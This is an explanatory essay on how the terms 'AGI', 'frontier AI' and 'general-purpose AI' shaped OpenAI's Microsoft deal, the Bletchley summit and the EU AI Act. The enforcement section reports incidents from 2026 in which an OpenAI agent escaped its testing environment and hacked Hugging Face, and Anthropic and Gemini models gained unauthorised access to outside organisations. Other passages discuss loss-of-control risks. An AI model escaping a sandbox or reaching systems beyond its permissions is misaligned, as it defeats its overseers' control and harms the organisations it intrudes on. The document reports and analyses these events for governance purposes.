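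OpenAI has since adopted a more conventional structure. In October 2025 its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. The restructuring removed the limit on investors' returns, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*, and left the nonprofit foundation with 26% of the shares. Microsoft's 27% was worth about $135 billion. The mission still refers to AGI, and OpenAI writes in *Our structure* that the mission guides everything it does. By the end of April 2026, however, both of the 2019 arrangements that had restricted investors, the limit on returns and the AGI clause, were gone.

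### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped to found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years. In February 2024 he sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. His case relied partly on the AGI clause. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year before, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. He cited its exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for advanced sommeliers. He also quoted Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early "(yet still incomplete)" version of AGI.

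Passing the bar exam does not show that GPT-4 can do a lawyer's job, let alone most economically valuable work, which is the standard in the charter's definition of AGI. The complaint used a looser meaning, a machine with "intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which GPT-4 could more plausibly meet.

Musk had a better point about who would decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days and most of the directors then left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their successors with Microsoft's approval, and that they were "ill equipped by design" to make that judgment. He worried that a board on good terms with Microsoft might never declare AGI, whereas Siegler had worried that an independent board might declare it early to escape from Microsoft.

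In a second complaint, in August 2024, Musk asked a court to declare the Microsoft licence void or, failing that, to rule on whether GPT-4 and its successors were AGI, according to the text that legalpdf published in *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*. OpenAI denied that they were. In its April 2025 reply, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of leaving because the other founders had refused him control of the company. It also described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", leaving out the charter's words about economically valuable work.

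No court decided what AGI meant. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for his claims. The claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and announced an appeal. The licence terms he had attacked were no longer in force by the time of the verdict.

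### Second thoughts about the word

The leaders of both companies had meanwhile begun to play the term down. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in February 2025 that a company claiming an AGI milestone for itself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". In March OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment but now saw it as one step in a gradual progression toward more useful systems. Altman said in August that AGI was "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out the irony that the two companies signed the October 2025 agreement, with its expert panel, only a few months later.

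A contract that treats AGI very differently from earlier models is hard to apply if AI improves gradually and the first AGI is only slightly better than the model before it. In that case, an expert panel can choose a cutoff but cannot justify it on technical grounds, because the technology has no clear boundary there. OpenAI's public writing also focused increasingly on superintelligence.

Altman published a new statement of principles on 26 April 2026, the day before the AGI clause ended. The charter mentions AGI 12 times and the new statement twice, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found the new statement more political in tone and more concerned with the present.

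OpenAI's new document, *Our principles*, omits the charter's promise to assist a rival. It instead predicts periods when the company will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This covers more situations than the charter did, because it does not require a rival to be ahead. But it does not commit OpenAI to act, as the charter did, and it has no trigger comparable to "a better-than-even chance" within two years. OpenAI would therefore find it easier to live up to, and any failure to do so would be harder for outsiders to prove.

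### A sales pitch or a standard

Critics have argued for some time that the idea of AGI mainly serves the companies that promise it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, made this case in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The report argues that the claim that AGI is always just around the corner helps companies attract capital despite their losses. It argues that the claim also helps them resist regulation, because the drawbacks of AI today, such as its energy use, look small beside the benefits AGI will supposedly bring.

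*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (2025), by Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Christopher Graziul and colleagues, is aimed at scientists and argues that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people who want different things and makes value choices look purely technical. Relying on "generality" also lets researchers put off deciding what a system is for and who should benefit. The paper recommends more specific and varied goals, and a larger role for people outside the field in choosing them.

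OpenAI's history supports part of this criticism. Its charter defines AGI by the work a system can do, while its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it by investors' profits, which shows how flexible the term is. The evidence that AGI won over investors is weaker, given the doubts at Microsoft, and a contract between two companies cannot show whether the word held back regulation. Governments had their own reasons for using it, particularly the rivalry between the United States and China.

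Stating a large goal in public also has a benefit, because outsiders can then hold the company to it. Musk could quote OpenAI's mission against it only because OpenAI had written it down. Journalists could compare the charter with the new principles and notice that the promise to assist a rival was gone. State officials in California and Delaware had also objected that the old structure put OpenAI's duty to the public in conflict with its rewards to shareholders, and OpenAI restructured partly to satisfy them.

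So far, this accountability has produced more publicity than enforcement. Musk's case failed because it missed a legal deadline, and the two companies rewrote the AGI clause whenever it suited them. It is also very hard to prove that anyone has broken a promise as broad as benefiting all of humanity. The pledge to assist a rival was more useful to critics because it described an action that OpenAI would either take or not.

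### An attempt to measure AGI

In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus tried to define AGI in a way that could be tested. *A Definition of AGI* describes it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from decades of intelligence testing.

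The paper divides intelligence into ten areas, each worth 10% of the score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. A system scores 100% if it reaches the human standard in all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but nothing for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep learning from experience as an employee does.

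By this measure Musk was wrong about GPT-4, which was little more than a quarter of the way to AGI. But the total can mislead, according to the paper. A system could score 90% without being able to form lasting memories, and that gap would make it a poor substitute for a person in many jobs. Weighting each area equally is also a choice, and an employer might care far more about memory than speed.

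The expert panel could have used the score, but it would not have been enough to determine whether an AI was AGI under the contract. Hendrycks and his co-authors tested for the mental abilities of an educated adult, while OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a test of economically valuable work. An AI that scored 100% might still lack the training to work as a surgeon or an electrician, just as most well-educated adults do.

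## "Frontier AI" and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. It renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and on 1 and 2 November it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI. The term "frontier" describes a model relative to other models rather than to people, so governments that disagreed about whether machines would ever match human intelligence could still discuss frontier AI.

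### Earlier uses

Shortly before the summit, Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science, searched for the origin of the phrase "frontier AI" and published the results in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The Oxford English Dictionary had no entry for the phrase, but it defined the adjective "frontier" as pioneering or at the cutting edge, with an example from 1955 about guided missiles. She found the phrase itself in the news database Nexis from about 2018, quite often in Chinese sources. China Daily reported in March 2018 that China's science minister wanted to train people to work on "frontier AI-related science issues". In the academic database Scopus, she found only nine articles for "frontier AI" and three for "frontier artificial intelligence". The earliest in each group came from Chinese researchers in 2019, one on medicine and one on finance.

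In these uses the phrase meant advanced research and did not suggest special danger. Jack Stilgoe, an academic who works on responsible AI, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined the term. Nerlich found earlier uses, but the link with danger was new in 2023, and OpenAI employees helped to create it.

### From a research paper to a government taskforce

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed rules, such as risk assessments, would have to apply before anyone knew what a model could do.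 They did not think any model then on sale had such capabilities, but advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

"Frontier AI Regulation" deliberately avoided the term "general-purpose AI", which the European Union was already using in its draft AI Act, because the paper covered a narrower group of models. It also acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a law, since a regulator would have to estimate how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules applied to it. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier AI as development that pushes at the limits of what AI can do. A regulator might identify such development by looking for models trained with more compute than any already in use.

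Four of the paper's 24 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two listed Google DeepMind and one listed Microsoft. Another had worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Three of the six lead authors were at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The rest of the 24 came mostly from universities and research institutes. The paper stated that not every author endorsed every claim.

These companies would have had to obey the paper's proposed rules, which included registration, reporting to regulators, outside scrutiny of models and possibly licences, so it is hard to read the paper simply as an attempt to escape regulation. But strict rules can protect companies already large enough to comply with them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that rules written with industry's help might favour industry.

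On 26 July Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) announced it as an industry body that would support safety research, identify good practices and share information with governments. Only organisations that built and released frontier models could join. The journalist Paolo Confino, in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (2023), wrote that it was possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

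The Forum defined frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this excludes every existing model, because none exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, objected to the term "frontier model" that month. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him calling it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation.

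When the British government renamed its taskforce in September, it said the new name reflected the team's focus. The government's definition of frontier AI was almost identical to one that three of the July paper's authors had published in a blog post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford. This similarity is the clearest evidence that the paper's vocabulary reached the government, though the government had switched to a different definition by the summit.

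| Date in 2023 | Who used the term | What made a model "frontier" | Did the best model on sale qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July | Anderljung and colleagues | It could have severely dangerous capabilities | Probably not |
| 26 July | Frontier Model Forum | It exceeded the most advanced existing models | No, if read literally |
| September | British taskforce | It could have severely dangerous capabilities | Unclear |
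| October | British summit organisers | It matched or exceeded the most advanced existing models | Yes |

The October definition partly addressed Strait's criticism by including existing models again. It also resembled the alternative that some of the July paper's authors had preferred, because it ranked models by ability and left the question of danger for later.

### What the summit covered

The organisers set out their plans in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event. They defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that could handle many kinds of task and were at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". Their plans also covered narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as a model for bioengineering. The July paper had left such systems out. It discussed a drug-discovery program that had produced more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules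 when researchers asked for them, and suggested that separate, more targeted rules would suit such programs better.

The summit did not cover low-risk narrow systems or foundation models behind the frontier. For example, a model that was the best in the world in 2021 would have been outside the summit's scope by 2023, even if thousands of employers were using it to screen job applications and it discriminated against older applicants.

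The organisers focused on the risks of misuse, such as using AI to help plan a biological attack or a cyberattack, and of losing control over advanced systems that do not act in line with human values and intentions. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, described these in *What does the future of AI look like?* as the two biggest potential risks to the world. He expected companies to release much more powerful models, with unknown capabilities, within a year.

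The UK government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other bodies. It denied playing down these risks, arguing that they were better handled through each country's own policies and existing international work, including at the OECD and the Council of Europe.

The summit's background papers covered more than its agenda. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from 25 October, has a section on false information, disrupted labour markets and bias, and warns that biased systems could do serious damage in recruitment, lending and healthcare. It also names the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as current examples of frontier AI. Yet the government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which accompanied it, states that future systems will need better memory, planning and autonomy to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". Both papers use the same definition,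 which the best existing models meet automatically. The inconsistency is probably a drafting slip, but an understandable one, because the term was supposed to describe the leading models of 2023 while most of the fears concerned models that did not exist yet.

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The declaration acknowledges that AI already poses significant risks in areas of daily life such as housing, jobs, health and justice. It lists fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight among the issues that need attention, and calls them all "critically important".

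The governments promised more on frontier AI than on the risks of AI in daily life, where they mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation. They resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on these risks, build a shared scientific understanding of them, develop safety tests and meet again in 2024, though none of these promises was legally binding.

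### Extreme risks without AGI

The Bletchley Declaration contains none of the words "AGI", "superintelligence", "existential" or "extinction". It refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where safety researchers might have written about a machine that escapes human control. A government that considered AGI a fantasy could sign it, because it only had to accept that companies did not fully understand their best models and that the next ones would be stronger.

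The annex on future risks argues that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", because a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on how many tasks it can do as well as a human. A model that was far better than people at designing toxins but failed at ordinary office tasks would be dangerous without being AGI.

The experts consulted for the annex also disagreed about when the first AGI would arrive. Their estimates ran from 2025 to 2070, and some thought it never would. According to the annex, many of those who expected it soon had a commercial interest in saying so.

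The idea of AGI remained even where the word was left out. The annex concludes that there is not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, though many experts consider one highly unlikely. The discussion paper refers to "advanced general-purpose AI agents" that could do most economically valuable tasks better than human experts. This is very close to OpenAI's charter definition of AGI, which the paper quotes in a note.

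The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) records a whole session on loss of control. In the chair's summary of the event, the government reported that participants found the dangers of misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

Because "frontier" is a relative term that moves as models improve, the governments could also write a declaration meant to last without predicting when any particular ability would appear. But they left it unclear how severe a loss of control they had in mind. Their wording could describe a customer-service bot that ignores its instructions or a system that nobody can switch off.

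The term "frontier AI" may have made agreement easier, but the declaration alone cannot prove it. Better evidence would be an early draft that mentioned AGI, or an account from a negotiator whose government had refused to accept that term.

### The objections and the organisers' replies

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) argued that people should reject the term "frontier AI" because it evokes conquest and leaves out the harms that AI already causes.

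Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) develops the first of these criticisms, arguing that the idea of land "up for grabs", from gold rushes to new frontiers, let Americans justify imperialism and exploitation, and that the same could happen with AI. AI companies have treated other people's writing and pictures as free to take for training data, much as settlers treated inhabited land as empty.

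The summit papers, however, use "frontier" mainly to warn of danger, not to invite conquest. Nerlich, in Making Science Public, compared the term to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because it can suggest pioneering work or an existential threat. She thought this ambiguity probably helped the term attract attention. The metaphor may affect how people feel about AI companies, but nobody has shown that it changed what the officials at Bletchley decided.

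There is more evidence for the second criticism, because the organisers excluded some present harms. On 30 October, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations called the event a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, which campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, according to its *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). Computer Weekly reported that Amnesty International, Mozilla and the Open Data Institute also signed.

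The letter's signatories considered the summit "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". They also objected to the guest list, because the companies that built these systems were helping to shape the rules while the workers and communities most affected by AI had little say. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, pointed out that AI was already influencing who got hired and fired.

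Sunak agreed that existential risk was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but defended the focus on it because the consequences would be so serious if the worst happened. His government said other forums were already working on present harms. The organisers said they had to limit the guest list to about 100 people to keep the discussion focused. They held four official events beforehand with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, took questions from the public online, and arranged for the technology secretary to meet civil society groups.

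The replies are more convincing about the summit's subject than about its guest list. A summit can reasonably concentrate on risks that other forums neglect, but an online question session does not give a union as much influence as a company in the room. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from a session on the second day, lists leaders from ten countries, the European Union and the AI industry, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list any unions or civil society groups, or China, which had joined the declaration.

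Keller (2024), in *Beyond the Buzz*, complained more broadly that companies now define most of the vocabulary of AI and that politicians repeat it. "Frontier AI" fits that description only partly, because many academics helped write the July paper. Some supporters of the term also recognised its limits. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, for example, advised against limiting AI governance to the most advanced models.

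The letter's signatories assumed that attention to remote risks would draw attention away from present ones. Researchers have since tested that assumption in experiments, but the summit cannot show whether it was correct, because nobody knows what a summit on bias or automation would have achieved.

### After Bletchley

The British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. Sunak announced the institute's launch at the summit. It is now a permanent body with its own staff, and one of the most lasting results of the events of 2023. The government's planning work has also lasted. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that officials across government have made wide use of scenarios that GO-Science first developed in 2023.

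In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held a second summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks and to say at what point those risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. The commitments used nearly the same definition of frontier AI as the Bletchley papers, but companies could sign without having a model that met it. Samsung, IBM and the South Korean firm Naver signed, though none had a model that matched the best in the world.

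The commitments that companies made in Seoul were voluntary and had no penalties. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies of this kind in 2023, so the commitments probably did more to get other companies to adopt them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the agreed deadline, and all three put the word "frontier" in the title. American legislators later made "frontier model" a legal category, so which companies had legal duties began to depend on how the term was defined.

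That deadline was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French government called it the AI Action Summit and chose five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust. The summit gave more attention to work and the public interest, as critics of Bletchley had wanted. About 60 countries and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the statement dealt too little with national security and lacked practical detail on global governance.

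Days later, on 14 February, Britain renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The government also added a team to study criminal misuse of AI. The scope changed less than the new name might suggest, since the organisers of the 2023 summit had already left bias to others. The institute, which still calls itself AISI, dropped "safety" from its full name but kept using the word "frontier". It publishes a *Frontier AI Trends Report* and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence laboratory to assess what frontier models can do.

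India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, called it the AI Impact Summit, and organised it around people, the planet and progress. One of its seven working groups covered "Safe and trusted AI", while others covered skills, inclusion, science and economic development. In just over two years, the summits' focus had broadened considerably, from the dangers of a few models to what AI could do for the world.

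### Whether another name would have led to the same agenda

Much of what happened in 2023 might have happened without the term "frontier AI". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its popularity put AI on governments' agendas. The British taskforce had its £100 million before it was renamed. In late May 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Sunak announced the summit about a week later, a month before *Frontier AI Regulation* came out.

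Fear of advanced AI was also spreading under other names. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) described how an argument about the dangers of AGI had gained influence among people in power. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credited the summit with bringing long-term risks to the forefront of the AI safety debate. It also noted how precisely the organisers had limited the subject to foundation models at the research frontier, and the choice of term did matter in setting that limit.

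A summit on "foundation models", the taskforce's original subject, would have included older models that millions of people used, and the organisers would have found it harder to justify leaving bias and misinformation to others. At a summit on AGI, delegates would first have had to discuss whether there was anything to discuss. The term "frontier AI" avoided both problems. Still, the organisers could have reached much the same agenda under the name "advanced AI", because they also listed the two risks they wanted to cover. The word "frontier" affected the scope mainly by excluding models that had fallen behind.

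The Paris summit best shows that the term "frontier AI", which Britain had introduced, could not by itself make a government put catastrophic risk first. By then the term was far better established than it had been in 2023, and companies had just published policies with "frontier" in their titles. The French government nevertheless chose a different agenda because it wanted to attract investment and promote European AI companies.

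## Why the European Union wrote "general-purpose AI" into law

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has one set of rules for applications of AI and another for the models they are built on. *AI Act* (2025), a short guide from the European Parliament's research service, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The law's first draft covered only applications. Lawmakers added the rules for models during negotiations, when they tried three names for the technology.

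### From uses to models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose, banning a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and setting strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as choosing between job applicants. A language model like GPT-3 had no single purpose, so it fitted none of the categories. A start-up that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, although only OpenAI knew what was in the training data and could change the model.

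The draft then went to the Council, where national governments negotiate, and to the elected Parliament. In late 2021 Slovenia, then chairing the Council, suggested leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act until someone put them to a particular use. France took the chair next and proposed duties for the developers of these systems. The governments adopted a version of the French approach on 6 December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their text defined a "general purpose AI system" as one meant to perform widely useful functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions. If customers could use a system for high-risk purposes, its developer would have to meet an adapted version of the high-risk requirements. The developer could avoid these requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions.

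The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had argued since 2021 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems. The AI Now Institute and dozens of other experts made the same case in April 2023, and said that a disclaimer should not free developers from responsibility. The Future of Life Institute worried mainly about catastrophe and AI Now about harms that AI was already causing, but both wanted developers to answer for their models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI wanted the duties to fall on companies that applied AI to high-risk tasks. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself.

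*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a stricter text with a new term, "foundation model", which Stanford researchers had coined two years earlier. The text would have required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law before releasing such a model, regardless of how customers planned to use it. Parliament also kept "general purpose AI system" as a separate category. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compares fitting these systems into the Act to putting a square peg into a round hole.

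More than 150 executives of European companies, including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, signed a letter warning that Parliament's text would damage Europe's competitiveness. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate uses of AI, with codes of conduct for the models and no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against the rules. Parliament's negotiators refused to drop the rules.

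The Commission then offered a compromise that used the term "general-purpose AI model", with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for those with "systemic risk". Negotiators agreed to this in December. The name combined "general-purpose" from the Council's text with "model" from Parliament's, and most of the definition's substance came from Parliament. The three governments got a code as a way to comply, but the duties were binding. They had objected to those duties, and would have raised much the same objections whatever the models were called.

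### What the definitions cover

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The model does not have to match people at any of those tasks, so it can qualify without being close to AGI.

Words such as "significant" and "wide" are open to dispute, and Schuett points out that EU law requires rules clear enough for companies to know precisely what their obligations are. In July 2025 the Commission added a numerical test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose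 AI models under the AI Act* (2025). A large model that does only one narrow job, such as voice transcription, still doesn't count, according to the consultancy inno3. The Council's 2022 text had listed speech recognition among the functions of a general-purpose system, so the legal meaning of "general-purpose" had changed.

The heavier duties depend on two further definitions. "High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A "systemic risk" is a risk specific to such capabilities that can spread at scale through the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

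Since capabilities are hard to measure, *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The law then classifies the model as posing systemic risk, though the developer can try to prove otherwise. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology advances. In its answers to common questions, the Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. The table applies these rules to four invented models.

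| Model | Training compute | Status under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Not general-purpose | None under the rules for models |
| Chatbot | 10^24 | General-purpose | Technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| Highly autonomous agent | 5 × 10^24 | General-purpose, but the Commission could designate it as a systemic risk | As for the chatbot, plus those in the next row if designated |
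| Larger chatbot | 2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | As for the chatbot, plus safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |

According to the European Commission, the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 to capture the most advanced models. The Commission estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros. California later set its threshold ten times as high.

### Frontier risks under another name

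The upper category closely resembles what the British government called frontier AI, because both definitions compare a model with the most advanced ones.

The Act also took some of its description of the risks from Bletchley. It does not regulate AGI or superintelligence by name, but *Recital 110* warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments had agreed five weeks before the deal on the Act. Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but impose no duties themselves. This one attributes the concern about control to "international approaches". It also mentions help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. It then lists harmful bias, discrimination, disinformation and threats to privacy, most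 of which the British organisers had left to other forums.

The Act left the details to a code of practice. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, as the European Commission (2025) describes it, sets out practices for managing "risks from the most advanced models". Developers who follow the chapter can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act. It names four risks that they must always assess:

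- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must look for other systemic risks too, including risks to fundamental rights, but the code gives them more discretion over which ones to pursue. An earlier draft had put large-scale illegal discrimination on the compulsory list, and civil society groups protested when the drafters removed it. The experts who led work on the chapter included Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, first author on the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, so the chapter's similarity to the Bletchley agenda is unsurprising. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

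### Enforcement in 2026

Model developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrections, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

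Lawmakers amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without consent, and left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. Because of the delay, a law originally written about uses of AI is regulating models before most of its requirements for high-risk uses apply.

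The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Earlier that summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Google disclosed a similar incident in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

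The code's section on loss of control anticipates events like these, but the Act may not cover them. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues instead that the exemption for research and testing ends once a company deploys a system, even if only its own staff use it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is exempt. Recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contains support for both readings. It excludes research before a model reaches the market, but it also states that models with systemic risks should always be subject to the relevant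 obligations.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, reports that by late November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Campaigners and two members of the European Parliament had also written to EU leaders demanding full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations. In summarising the letter, Uuk calls the Act's provisions "Europe's frontier AI rules".

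### Neutral wording or legal tradition

The Act covers more kinds of harm than the Bletchley agenda did. "General-purpose AI" sounds more neutral than "frontier AI" or "superintelligence", but the choice of term explains little of the difference. The Commission's 2021 draft had no term for general-purpose AI, yet it already protected health, safety and fundamental rights. It adapted the EU's long-standing method for regulating products, which is why the Act's definitions still include CE marking, product recalls and conformity assessment. "Systemic risk" also had a European precedent in the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires very large online platforms to assess their effects on public health, elections and fundamental rights.

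Parliament's 2023 text is the best comparison, because it used "foundation model" and covered at least as many risks as the final law. The code of practice is also useful, because it kept "general-purpose AI" but had a shorter list of compulsory risks than the recital.

Europe's legal tradition is also only a partial explanation. Regulators of toys or lifts don't have to consider products that copy themselves, and the Act's warning about control came from an international declaration on frontier AI. Product law may even have weakened the Act's coverage of that risk, because duties under product law usually begin when a product reaches the market, while an AI model can escape earlier, during testing.

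The International AI Safety Report is better evidence that the term mattered, because no product law determined its contents. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI. Bengio led the work, and the first full edition, in January 2025, was about "general-purpose AI", which it defined as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as bias, privacy, jobs and the environment. Harms from older models would have been hard to justify including in a report limited to frontier models. But the writers may have chosen the broader term because they already wanted to discuss those harms, and an advisory panel with members from 30 countries would probably have asked them to do so anyway.

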